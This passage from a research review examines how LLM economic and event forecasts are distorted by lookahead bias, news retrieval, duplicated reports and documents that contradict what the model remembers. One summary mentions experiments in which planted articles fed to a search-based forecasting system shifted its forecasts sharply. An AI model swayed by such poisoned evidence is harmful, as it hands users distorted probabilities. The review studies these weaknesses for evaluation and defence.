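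The answers dated 2030 are more relevant to a question about a future collapse, because they show how the models interpret crisis figures they don't recognise. Given high inflation and slow growth, the models predicted that the central bank would raise its rate, although the figures came from the early part of the worst American recession since the 1930s. A model that really ignored its training data and had only a few current statistics could miss the start of the next crisis in the same way. Three figures are too few for anyone to forecast from, and the models were forecasting an interest rate, not the probability of a collapse. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a model with less background knowledge judges danger more objectively.

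The sample answers for May 2021 showed the opposite pattern. The models attributed the weak growth to the last stage of the pandemic and predicted a rebound when given the real date, but predicted stagnation or decline when the date was changed to 2030. The bias can therefore make a forecast too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on what happened next, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct a backtest of collapse forecasts.

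### What a failed test means

A model could fail the first test without any lookahead bias. It might react to the year itself, for example because 2030 appears in science fiction, though Eliseev and Seleznev, who mention this possibility, admit that it sounds far-fetched. It might also misread the prompt by treating the forecast date as the real cutoff and everything before it as allowed, which would fit many of the answers about November 2008. The second test removes this ambiguity by making the two dates the same, but it can't separate lookahead bias from context bias.

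To see how much the year matters by itself, they set the cutoff at August 2025, close to the models' release dates, so the models had little or nothing to ignore. They then gave the models statistics from five different dates and moved the supposed forecast date forward, as far as 2035. The forecasts varied somewhat with the date, but usually much less than they had between the real date and 2030.

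Qwen3 was the main exception. Some of its growth forecasts depended on the month in the prompt, so comparing a forecast from a prompt dated May with one from a prompt dated February 2030 exaggerated the gap. Large differences remained when the months matched. With the statistics for February 2025, its inflation and growth forecasts varied about as much between future dates as between the real date and 2030. A failure on that date is therefore weak evidence of lookahead bias, but the gaps for 2008 are too large for this variation to explain.

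Even if the models had passed, they might still have used the knowledge they were told to ignore, because it could affect both answers equally. The results also cover only one strict prompt with three statistics. In preliminary runs with a softer prompt, the models sometimes mentioned later precedents even in answers dated 2030, but they almost never did so with the strict prompt. Its capital letters and exclamation marks apparently changed what the models wrote, though the forecasts still depended on the date.

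Eliseev and Seleznev chose models that answer without long reasoning because they are faster to test, and they note that the method works unchanged for reasoning models. It is hard to guess from these results how reasoning models would perform. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to remove a forbidden fact. But DeepSeek's two answers show that the number can change even when the text contains no forbidden facts, and it isn't clear that longer reasoning would fix that.

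### Measuring what a model recalls

The fake date tests compare finished forecasts. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure memory separately and then check whether the forecasts depend on it. They give Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, a company's name, its stock-market symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown". They don't look at the answer itself but at the token probabilities behind it, and define

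lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1 means the model gives a definite direction, and a value near 0 means it answers "unknown". The prompt contains no news, so a definite direction has to come from training.

Kodak is the most striking example. On July 28, 2020, the company announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its shares rose by about 318% the next day. Given only the company and the date, the model assigned a probability of 0.9999 to "up". A correct forecast from the original headline would therefore not demonstrate skill, because the model could have recalled the outcome. Across all companies, the average lookahead propensity was clearly positive for years in the training data and fell almost to zero right after the cutoff in December 2023.

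The next step is a regression, a statistical method for estimating how an outcome varies with several factors at once:

return = a + b × forecast + c × propensity + d × (forecast × propensity)

Here the forecast is the model's reading of a news headline. If d is positive, the forecasts work better on days the model remembers better, which suggests that they rely partly on memory. On average, when the forecast was one step higher, such as positive instead of neutral, the next-day return was 0.21 percentage points higher. This effect grew by 0.067 points, or about a third, when the propensity was one standard deviation higher. The same test on companies' investment spending gave an increase of about 12%.

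The pattern disappeared for dates after the training cutoff, which is evidence that it came from memory and not from heavily reported days being easier to forecast. However, the post-cutoff sample of stock returns covers only 2024, so a weak effect could have gone undetected. The estimates suggest that memory explains only part of the forecasts' success.

To apply this measure to collapses, one could ask the model whether a country's GDP per head fell by at least 10% in a given period, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the allowed answers. A confident "no" would be weak evidence of recall, because collapses are so rare that a model could put 0.99 on "no" even if it has memorised nothing about the country. A confident "yes" for a country that did collapse would be much better evidence. With share prices, a confident answer either way suggests recall, because they rise about as often as they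 fall. The method also requires access to token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

Not every study of this kind finds a leak. Izadyar (2026), in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, had GPT-4o judge whether about 175,000 economic data releases from 1996 to 2024 would strengthen or weaken a currency. He left out the dates instead of telling the model to forget past events, so each prompt had only the currency, the name of the statistic, its new and previous values, and what analysts had expected. When he asked the model to guess the year of a release, it was right 5.6% of the time on average, compared with about 3.4% for random guessing among 29 years.

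Three other checks also found no sign of lookahead bias. In one, Izadyar compared GPT-4o with GPT-3.5, whose training data end two years earlier. If memory had helped GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 should have done significantly worse in those two years, but it did not. Two years of exchange rates are not much data, but all four checks gave the same result.

This is compatible with the failures of the other models. A single undated trade figure gives a model very little to match against its memory, whereas "November 15, 2008" gives it a great deal. The details in a prompt may therefore affect the answer more than an instruction to ignore training data. A question about whether the American economy will collapse by 2036 names both the country and the period, so it brings up what the model has stored about American debt, past crises and predictions of collapse. Telling the model to ignore that information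 probably won't remove its influence.

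## Why forgetting cannot be proved, and what can replace it

The fake date tests showed that three models used knowledge the prompt had forbidden. Lopez-Lira and colleagues use a short mathematical proof to argue that even if another model passed every such test, its answers couldn't prove that it had ignored any forbidden knowledge.

### The proof

Imagine that a researcher asks a current model to answer as if it were early 2009: will Greek GDP fall by 10% within five years? The proof needs four symbols:

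- Q is the question.
- P is the instruction to ignore everything after early 2009.
- θ is the model's actual set of weights, which come from training on text up to the present.
- θ₂₀₀₉ is the set of weights that the same training would have produced from text up to early 2009.

The researcher wants to know how a model with weights θ₂₀₀₉ would answer Q, but she only sees how the model with weights θ answers Q and P together. Four premises imply that she can't infer the first answer from the second.

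1. The training text behind θ includes the outcome, and knowing the outcome could change the answer.
2. P does not alter θ. It only changes how the model uses its weights, and nobody can see from the output how it does so.
3. For every possible answer to Q, some set of weights would produce that answer.
4. Nothing is known in advance about how the answer under P relates to the answer from θ₂₀₀₉.

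Suppose the model answers yes. By premise 3, some weights would answer yes to Q and others would answer no. We can therefore describe one world in which θ₂₀₀₉ answers yes and another in which it answers no. The actual model, the instruction and the observed "yes" are the same in both worlds, and under premise 4 we have no grounds for ruling out either. The same argument applies if the model answers no, if it writes a probability, or if the researcher tries a hundred different instructions.

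A model may forecast well because of skill or because it has memorized the outcome. When it forecasts badly, it may have no information about the outcome, or it may have memorized the outcome but be imitating what people believed at the time.

GPT-4o's behaviour illustrates the second ambiguity. It was nearly equally accurate before and after a pretend cutoff in 2010 when given the mildest of three versions of the instruction. In that version, only the system message (the standing text that precedes a conversation) mentioned the cutoff, and the user asked what the first estimate of growth in a given quarter had been. When the user's message also told GPT-4o to restrict its knowledge to the end of 2010, it declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and placed growth on the correct side of 2.5% for nine of the other 13.

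The firmer instruction clearly changed GPT-4o's answers. But the model could give the same figures almost perfectly under the milder instruction, and its weights had not changed, so it still contained the information it did not use.

### How far the premises hold

Premise 2 is true of any instruction in a prompt, and premise 3 is a safe assumption for a model with billions of adjustable numbers. Premise 1 holds for a forecast whose outcome is in the training text, but it fails for simple tasks such as copying a company's name out of a document from 2007, where later events don't affect the answer.

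Lopez-Lira and colleagues rely mainly on premise 4 to conclude that the model's output provides no information about the answer the researcher wants. This follows if researchers assume nothing about θ₂₀₀₉, but they do know something about it. It would be the product of a particular training process and particular texts, and little written by early 2009 would lead a model to give a 95% chance of a Greek slump. An answer of 95% is therefore strong evidence that the instruction failed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues use the same reasoning when they treat implausibly high accuracy as a sign of failure. Output can therefore provide evidence about forgetting, although their proof shows that output alone can't establish it.

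A test that fails to bring out a piece of knowledge doesn't prove that the model has forgotten it, because a different prompt may still bring it out. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models were told to ignore everything after a certain date. The instruction worked fairly well when a question asked directly for a later fact, and much less well when the fact only influenced the answer. A model might give no answer when asked whether Lehman Brothers failed, and still produce a forecast that reflects the failure.

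Premise 1 fails for a question about a collapse by 2036, because no training text contains the outcome. The model's actual weights are already the ones the researcher wants, so the proof is not an objection to a plain forecast, though that forecast may be poor for other reasons.

The problem returns if the user adds "ignore your training data". The user now wants the answer of a model trained on different text, perhaps everything except published predictions of collapse, but hasn't specified which text to leave out. Nobody has trained that model, and we can't tell from the output whether the existing model has imitated its answer.

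### Masking the names and dates

Masking changes the question, not the model, by removing names, dates and other details that could lead the model to recall the outcome. Lopez-Lira and colleagues set two conditions for it to work: later information must not affect the answer to the masked question, and the model must beat a simple baseline. If the model doesn't beat the baseline, nobody can tell whether it lacks skill or the masking removed everything useful from the text.

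They tested masking on earnings calls, in which executives discuss a company's results with investors. A model replaced the names, places, products, dates and numbers in each opening statement with placeholders, and GPT-4o was then asked to identify the company and the quarter. GPT-4o named the company in all 196 calls by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It got the quarter and year right for 93% of Apple's calls, but for only 2% of Meta's and 1% of Microsoft's. Among companies in general, it identified 66% of the large ones and 31% of the small ones.

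Masked companies are harder to identify from short texts. GPT-4o named the right company 7.5% of the time when given a single masked headline about a company in the largest tenth. This is weak evidence of recognition, because a table by Lopez-Lira and colleagues shows that always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%. They compare the result with the 1.4% expected from random guessing, which it exceeds more than fivefold.

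Recognising a company is also different from remembering what happened to it. When GPT-4o received at least ten masked headlines about a company from the same month at once, it identified the company in 21% of cases from before its training cutoff and 29% from after it. The later figure is based on only 133 cases. The model can't have memorised outcomes from after the cutoff, so identifying a company doesn't prove that a forecast from masked headlines drew on memory, though it could have.

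Masking a country's identity should be harder than masking a company's, because there are far fewer countries. A description of a euro member with debt above 100% of GDP and a deficit that its government had understated identifies Greece almost as clearly as the name would. If the researcher removes those details, the model has little information left for judging the risk.

Studies disagree about how much this loss of detail matters. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite one in which forecasts from anonymised headlines beat forecasts from the originals, perhaps because general knowledge about a company is a distraction. In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) cite another in which losing the information did more harm than the bias.

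If a model beat a baseline on masked economies that it couldn't identify, that would be fairly good evidence that the model can rank economies by their risk of collapse. It would not validate the probability the model gives for the United States when the question names the country.

### Filtering out remembered cases

Another approach keeps the original questions, except those whose outcomes the model seems to have memorized. Roy and colleagues tried this with membership inference, a family of methods that use how well a model predicts a text's words to estimate whether the text was in its training data. They scored 42,800 prompts about 50 large American companies on seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights).

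After Roy and colleagues adjusted for differences in scale between the seven models' scores, the scores identified which models had a given date in their training data about as well as guessing would. The AUC fell from as high as 0.99 to between 0.49 and 0.54. The AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The unadjusted scores had done well because their scale could be used to identify the model, and therefore its training cutoff.

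Filtering by these scores didn't improve investment results either, and leaving out the weakest model worked better than any of the filters. An earlier version of the paper reported a large improvement, but the researchers withdrew that claim after finding several errors, including charging trading costs to the rival strategies but not to their own. A small benefit is still possible, since they had only 277 trading days of data and estimate that they would have needed about 862 to detect an effect of the size they observed.

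The recall test by Gao and colleagues has a firmer basis because they ask the model directly about the outcome, but it can't measure how much of a forecast comes from memory. On their scale from 0 to 1, average recall of share-price moves peaked at 0.88 in 2020. Recall of companies' investment spending was much lower overall, but also peaked in 2020, with a second peak in 2008. A filter that removes outcomes the model recalls would therefore tend to remove cases from crisis years, and a more accurate filter would remove more of them.

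People write a great deal about crises, so a filter that removes memorised cases will tend to remove the crises first. The backtest would then cover mostly quiet years. It could show whether a model raises false alarms, but it would give little evidence of whether the model would state a high probability before a collapse.

### Training a model to forget

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. Unlike an instruction, it changes the model's weights. Developers can use it for unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data. But Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that their proof still applies if a researcher sees only the model's answers. A fine-tuned model that no longer gives information about 2008 may have lost that information or may have learned not to reveal it. A researcher would need evidence from inside the model to tell which.

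If a model is small enough, researchers can train a second one without the unwanted data and use it as the standard of comparison. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (Ye, 2026) does this with programs that rank American shares by how much their prices will fluctuate over the next five days. These programs are not language models, and retraining one takes only 3 to 18 minutes. The study compares 3,200 pairs, each consisting of a program trained on five years of data and a version retrained from scratch without some of that data.

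In one example, a program that had never trained on 2020 ranked outcomes for that year almost as well as a version that had. Its predicted ranking had an average correlation of 0.51 with the actual one, compared with 0.55 for the other version. A good forecast for a deleted period therefore doesn't prove that the program remembers it. One unlearning method pushes predictions for the deleted period towards random noise, rather than towards what a program that had never trained on that period would predict. At its more aggressive settings, it also reduced the correlation in a later test year from 0.49 to 0.42.

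Ye tried four unlearning methods on each of the three best types of program. Only one of the twelve combinations stayed close to the retrained version in all four test periods, because a preset threshold happened to suit that case. Nobody could have known this without retraining the program. Where a program had memorised little about a year, the versions trained with and without that year's data behaved almost identically, so finding no trace of the data doesn't confirm that someone deleted it.

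Removing the 2020 data made the three best types of program more accurate in every later test year, most of all in the falling market of 2022. This might support telling a model to forget, but the same deletion slightly harmed a simple statistical model with four parameters, and none of the test years was as turbulent as 2020. The study therefore can't show whether a forecaster without crisis data would do better in the next crisis.

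Backtests also need a different cutoff for each forecast date, but unlearning is designed to erase data permanently, as *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) points out. A model that has forgotten everything after 2006 is no use for a forecast dated 2011.

Someone could try to make a model forget published predictions of a future economic collapse by fine-tuning it, then see whether its stated probability of collapse changes. A large change would suggest that the predictions had influenced the probability, but the fine-tuning might also have damaged the model's knowledge of debt or banking. The test would not show whether the probability before or after fine-tuning was closer to the true risk.

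### Models that never read about later events

A cleaner solution is to train a model only on text from before the forecast date. In the proof's notation, this means building θ₂₀₀₉ instead of trying to infer its answers. For *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch on web pages, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens.

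Such models also need example questions and answers to learn to follow instructions, but ordinary collections of these contain knowledge from after the models' cutoffs. Yan and colleagues therefore had a modern model write the examples from each year's web pages, using only words from the page and a fixed list of connecting words. A little hindsight could still get in, because modern models also chose the pages. But when the researchers measured how well each model predicted text from different years, they found a clear change at its cutoff.

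These models make it possible to measure lookahead bias directly. Yan and colleagues took 61,290 news headlines about companies from 2014 to 2024 and compared the judgments of a model whose training ended the year before each headline with those of the 2024 model. When a model without hindsight judged a headline one standard deviation more favourably, the next day's return was 0.283 percentage points higher. For the 2024 model, it was 0.330 points higher, so hindsight apparently increased the difference by about a sixth. Some of that increase might have occurred because the 2024 model is slightly better overall, since it scores higher on general tests than the 2013 model, but Yan and colleagues consider this unlikely.

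The main weakness of point-in-time models is their limited ability. The DatedGPT models whose results Yan and colleagues report in the main text score between 23% and 24% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes larger models, with up to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. Their common-sense reasoning and language comprehension approach those of Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B, which are also small models. Judging whether a country's debts will ruin its economy takes much more knowledge than judging whether a headline is good or bad for a share price.

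A backtest with date-limited models would give a record of collapse forecasts free of both lookahead bias and context bias, because a model with a 2013 cutoff has no training data from 2014, just as a current model has none from next year. But these models are weak forecasters, so their scores would be poor evidence of how well a much larger model forecasts. The DatedGPT series also starts too late to test forecasts of the 2008 crisis. The largest slump it could be used to forecast is that of 2020, which began with a pandemic.

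### Forecasts made before the outcome exists

The simplest safeguard is to record a forecast and wait for the outcome. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo to forecast US inflation for the current month and the next twelve, every hour from May 2024 to June 2025. For comparison, they ran a backtest with nearly the same prompt and pretend dates from January 2019 to April 2024.

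In the backtest, GPT-4 Turbo's estimates for the current month closely followed the large swings in inflation until April 2023, the training cutoff OpenAI gave when it announced the model. After that, they drifted away from the actual figures, even though inflation had become much steadier. The model's live forecasts for later months barely responded to changes in inflation. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's estimates were more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo's in both tests, but the gap was much smaller in the backtest.

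Lookahead bias probably explains only part of the difference. The live prompt contained no economic data, while the Cleveland estimates used recent data. If the April 2023 cutoff is right, GPT-4 Turbo's information was about two years old by the end. The experiment shows that the backtest was a poor guide to live performance, but it can't show how much of the difference arose because the model no longer had memorized outcomes to draw on and how much arose because it lacked recent news.

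Even the training cutoff was uncertain, because OpenAI's documentation gives December 2023 for the same model, eight months later than the date in the announcement. Recording forecasts before the outcome occurs avoids this problem.

Live tests yield few results, however. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn against treating similar accuracy before and after the cutoff as proof that memory played no part. If a model is right with probability p in n independent cases after the cutoff, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

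√(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose memory raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 70%. With only 17 monthly forecasts after the cutoff, the standard error of the accuracy measured there is about 12 percentage points, so the ten-point drop at the cutoff could easily go unnoticed. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, we would need about 150 months of forecasts after the cutoff, even with unlimited data from before it.

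Collapses are much rarer than monthly inflation figures. At Barro and Ursúa's rate of 3.7% a year, 36 countries would have about four new falls of 10% in GDP per head in three years, probably clustered together. A live test can show that a model forecasts common events well without remembering them, but not that this skill extends to collapses.

Forecasters could learn more from a live test by asking a model for the probabilities of 2%, 5% and 10% falls together. Across many countries, the milder falls happen often enough to give a useful score within a few years. A model that badly misjudges them would deserve little trust on the 10% fall, but a good score on them would not test its forecast of a collapse.

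## Experiments on the evidence the model is given

Adding "Use only current data" to a question about an economic collapse can make the model's forecast better or worse. It can make the forecast worse because recent articles contain a lot about what is going wrong and very little about how rarely economies collapse.

### How the instruction acts on a search

If the service has a search tool, several things happen between the question and the number. *The Corroboration Illusion* describes a typical forecasting system:

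1. The model writes search queries based on the question.
2. A search program fetches the articles that match them best.
3. The model rates how relevant each article is, and the system keeps the best ones.
4. The model summarises those articles.
5. The model writes several forecasts from the summary, and the system takes the median.

The instruction "Use only current data" could affect the search, the relevance ratings and the forecast itself. It would probably add words such as "latest" or "2026" to the queries, which favours news over economic history. A 2008 study of how often economies collapse might get a low relevance rating because its data are old. Under the instruction, the model should also give no weight to what it recalls when it writes the forecast. Base rates come from old data, so a model that follows the instruction strictly has to forecast without one unless an article mentions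 it. These are inferences from how such systems work, since nobody seems to have published the same forecast with and without the instruction.

A search for "economic collapse" returns articles about economic collapse even in calm years, because somebody is always predicting one. If such articles are almost as easy to find when no collapse is coming, finding them has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however alarming they are. A model that treats them as strong evidence is partly reacting to its own search terms.

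### What news adds and what it crowds out

*The Corroboration Illusion* mainly studies planted articles, which changed forecasts a lot regardless of the publisher on the label. Its experiments with genuine news are more relevant here. They used small open models and 500 questions from prediction sites, 15% of which resolved as yes.

| Forecaster | Mean forecast | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
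| Qwen2.5-7B without news | 33% | 0.159 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with news | 49% | 0.250 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with news, stricter filter and a reminder of base rates | 39% | 0.184 | 0.74 |
| Hermes-3 8B without news | 42% | 0.192 | 0.72 |
| Hermes-3 8B with news | 48% | 0.226 | 0.75 |
| 15% for every question | 15% | 0.127 | – |

News made both models slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, as measured by AUC, but it made their probabilities less accurate. Answering 15% every time would have earned a better Brier score than any of the models' forecasts. The theory of history in Bojic's study had a similar effect on forecasts for invented nations, shifting the probabilities without changing their ranking.

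More on-topic text seems to raise forecasts regardless of its content. Adding five articles written to be balanced raised the average forecast by another three to seven percentage points and worsened the Brier score in all three setups that used news. Combining separate forecasts may be a simple way to fix part of the problem. When Qwen made one forecast from each article and one without any articles, taking the median improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. These models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, though, and a much larger model may better account for the fact that most dramatic events don't happen.

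News improved larger models' accuracy on some topics and reduced it on others. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025, both without news and with up to ten news snippets. On the 25 finance questions, all four models did better with news, and their combined number of correct answers rose from 47 to 59 out of 100. On the 25 entertainment questions, the total fell from 63 to 49.

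Their Brier scores are harder to use. Without news, GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If it had always given the probability of "yes", and that probability had agreed with its answer, its score could have been no worse than 0.34 (0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1). When it answered "no", the model probably sometimes gave its confidence in that answer instead of the probability of "yes".

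Two of their examples show how news can mislead. In one, reports of record highs raised the forecast probability that the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13 from 34% to 54%, but it was not. In the other, headlines that American tariffs on China were "likely" to rise to 150% changed a model's answer from a correct "no" to "yes", although the question was whether tariffs would exceed 150% by the end of June. The second mistake is more worrying for forecasts of a collapse, because commentators call a collapse likely far more often than one occurs.

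Models may also choose poorly among articles. In a case study in *From Long News to Accurate Forecast* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 picked news one article at a time from a pool of ten to improve a numerical forecast. It chose a geopolitical headline before news about the domestic economy and housing, although a trained ranking program had placed that headline ninth. The forecast converged after five articles, compared with one when the ranking program chose. This is a single case, but a model asked about a collapse would plausibly also favor geopolitical news over housing data.

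*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) measures how strongly the latest figure affects a model's forecasts in a simpler setting, a game in which Qwen3-32B forecast a series of numbers for 40 rounds. When the latest number didn't help predict the next, the model overshot by about 0.46 points on average for each point it raised its forecast. The overshoot was still 0.26 points for a random walk, where the latest number is the best possible forecast.

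How far a model's expectations shift also depends on the model. *Bridging Expectation Signals* (2026) reports 720 experiments in which models' economic expectations generally moved in the direction of the news, unlike GPT-4's inflation forecasts, which fell when Pham and Cunningham mentioned the invasion of Ukraine. But after the same favourable signals, the average expectation was 9.3% for Gemini 1.5 and 4.8% for DeepSeek-V3 when both answered as a household.

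### When five articles are one report

Suppose the base rate of a collapse is 3%, and an analyst publishes a report with a likelihood ratio of 2. By Bayes' rule, the odds double from 3:97 to 6:97, which is a probability of 5.8%. Five newspapers then each run an article on the report. A model that treats the articles as independent evidence doubles the odds five times, to 96:97, and gets 49.7%. The right answer is still 5.8%, because all five articles depend on one analyst.

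Copies are common in real news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019. The true share must be higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so missed many matching copies.

They then gave four models false statements about invented people, which no model could check against its training data, and asked whether each was true. The reports came from invented outlets. This is the share of false statements that each model accepted:

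| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and a note that they are one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Llama and phi4 treated copies of a report as confirmation, and the note made no clear difference to either. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected when given the note. Three copies of one report should count the same as a single report, and it accepted statements backed by a single report 64% of the time. With three copies and the note, it accepted none.

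The models weren't just multiplying likelihood ratios either. With ten copies, acceptance dropped to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4, so the jump to 49.7% in the example shows how large the error could get but can't be used to predict what a given model will do. The models also answered true or false, so their answers can't show how far a stated probability would have moved.

Copies in new words may do more damage than exact ones. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models strongly discount exact repetition. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models web documents that opposed their initial answers to controversial questions. Rewordings of a single document reversed between 70% and 77% of the answers, while separate documents reversed 63% to 68%. (Separate documents did work faster. When an answer changed, it took about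 1.3 to 1.5 of them, against 1.7 to 2.2 rewordings.)

Software that looks for similar text won't reliably catch such copies. The detector that Metales and colleagues used found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 articles that language models had rewritten.

A model may recognise that several sources share an origin and still not take this into account. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) covers the equivalent problem in medicine, where several papers can come from one clinical trial. Models gave such papers too much weight as separate evidence, although they could recognise the common trial when asked in a separate call.

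Telling the model to count each source once is right when the reports are copies, but two journalists who interview the same official may each learn something new. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate how much weight such reports should get. In their setup each report is right 65% of the time, so its likelihood ratio is 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, and should raise a 3% probability to 16.5%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, they count as 1.7 reports and should raise it to 8.1%. If they are copies, they count as one and should raise it to 5.4%.

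The instruction was tested on four recent models with 2,976 such problems, each of which stated how reliable and how closely related the reports were. When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly, and their answers went from almost exactly right to typically 21 percentage points off. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of 744 cases and became slightly more accurate. Claude Haiku 5.5 became less accurate when the errors were unrelated and more accurate when the reports were copies.

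The best models can evidently weigh related reports correctly when the prompt specifies how closely the reports are related. News articles about a coming collapse don't include that information, so the result doesn't show that the same models would estimate 5.8% from five articles.

### Event counts from 22 countries

A table of figures is drier than an article, which passes on someone's selection of events, and its contents are harder to double count. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested whether such figures help two older models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, predict conflict. The models had to predict whether deaths in a 30-day period would exceed 130% of their recent level. In one version they had only the name of the country and the period, so they had to rely on recall. In the other they also had the number of violent events and protests in each of three earlier months.

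The test set had 660 cases from 22 countries. Nemkova grouped the countries by the number of English-language news articles per event, which ranged from 0.29 for Myanmar to 63.9 for Israel. The counts below are calculated from her published accuracy figures.

| Coverage | Model | Escalations caught, recall only | Escalations caught, with event counts | False alarms, recall only | False alarms, with event counts |
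|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little (53 escalations in 210 cases) | Llama | 53 | 21 | 157 | 49 |
| | GPT-4o | 32 | 8 | 113 | 35 |
| Medium (74 in 330) | Llama | 55 | 18 | 156 | 78 |
| | GPT-4o | 36 | 13 | 92 | 71 |
| Heavy (5 in 120) | Llama | 2 | 3 | 33 | 32 |
| | GPT-4o | 0 | 3 | 0 | 24 |

From recall alone, Llama predicted an escalation in all 210 cases from seven little-covered countries (Burkina Faso, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Myanmar, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen). GPT-4o predicted none in the 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, missing all five that occurred. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting, which is hard to dispute for these two groups of countries.

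Her claim that the event counts made things worse is less secure, because it depends on the score. She uses F1, which combines the share of escalations caught with the share of "yes" answers that were right. It fell from 0.374 to 0.252 for Llama and from 0.333 to 0.168 for GPT-4o. But F1 gives no credit for a correct "no", so a model that always answers yes does rather well on it. In the little-covered countries, the event counts raised Llama's total of correct answers from 53 to 129 out of 210. (Always answering no would have got 157.)

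A fairer measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the rate of "yes" answers before escalations divided by the rate before other months. In the little-covered countries, Llama's ratio was exactly 1 from recall and about 1.3 with the event counts, so the counts helped a little. They didn't help GPT-4o, which said "yes" less often before escalations than before other months in both versions. In the countries with medium coverage, the ratio fell below 1 for both models once they had the counts. Both models caught more escalations in the heavily covered countries, but five cases are too few to mean much.

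A simple statistical model had an F1 of 0.402 without being given the countries' names. It had recent death counts and 968 earlier cases to learn from. The language models had three older event counts, no death counts and no examples, even though the question was about deaths. Nemkova takes the statistical model's score as proof that the information was available and the language models failed to use it, but the language models weren't given the same information.

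The same habit could easily affect a collapse forecast. A model might give a country with a reputation for crises a high probability every year, and a rich country a low one, whatever the latest figures show. Some of that difference would be justified, because base rates differ between countries. But the conflict answers were only yes or no, so they can't show whether the probabilities behind them were reasonable.

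### When documents contradict recall

Current data are most useful when they correct something the model remembers, such as an old debt figure. Whether the model then uses the document or its memory depends heavily on the instruction. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a sentence with a wrong answer to a factual question. When told to answer "based ONLY on" the document, all five did so essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they still gave the document's answer in these shares of cases:

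- GPT-5.5: 6%
- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 8%
- Gemini 2.5 Flash: 12%
- Llama 4 Maverick: 51%
- DeepSeek V3: 71%

Claude also accepted the wrong sentence more often when it came with the question (99% of the time) than when it came after Claude had given its own answer (85%). Someone who asks for the probability of a collapse before pasting in the news may therefore see a smaller change than someone who starts with the news.

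Models accept a false statement much less often when the rest of the text is genuine. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed one statement in a passage and used only questions that a model had answered correctly without documents. They told the model either to trust the documents even if they seemed mistaken (the strict prompt) or that it could overrule them (the soft prompt). When the false statement was near the beginning, GPT-5.6 switched to the wrong answer in 20% of cases with the strict prompt and 8% with the soft one. Across fifteen systems and three sets of questions, the strict prompt raised the average rate of switching by 11 to 13.5 percentage points. In a smaller check on two models, the strict prompt did not clearly increase the number of wrong answers that accurate documents corrected.

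A plausible passage can also sway a model that has been told to ignore it. In *Task Matters* by Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), GPT-5.2 was told to answer from its own knowledge and ignore the passage. Its accuracy was 89% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 72% when the passage contradicted it with an implausible claim, and 34% when the contradicting claim was plausible. GPT-5.5 did far better in Jeripity Venkata's test, but in that test the wrong answer was a single sentence and the prompt included a warning that the document might contain errors. Most alarming articles about the economy are closer to the plausible passages in *Task Matters*.

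The position of evidence also has an effect. Naphade found that the first documents in a set influenced answers the most, and *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that news summaries stay closest to the first article. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a false statement misled models most often near the end of the text. These results can all be true, since the first two concern the order of documents and the third concerns the place of a sentence within a text. There is less evidence on tone. Jeripity Venkata cites one study in which assertive wording made models follow a text more often, and another that found almost no such relationship in real documents.

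The model's own report of which article changed its answer is unreliable. Llama-3.1-70B correctly named the most influential document for only 26% of Naphade's questions, which had about nine documents each.

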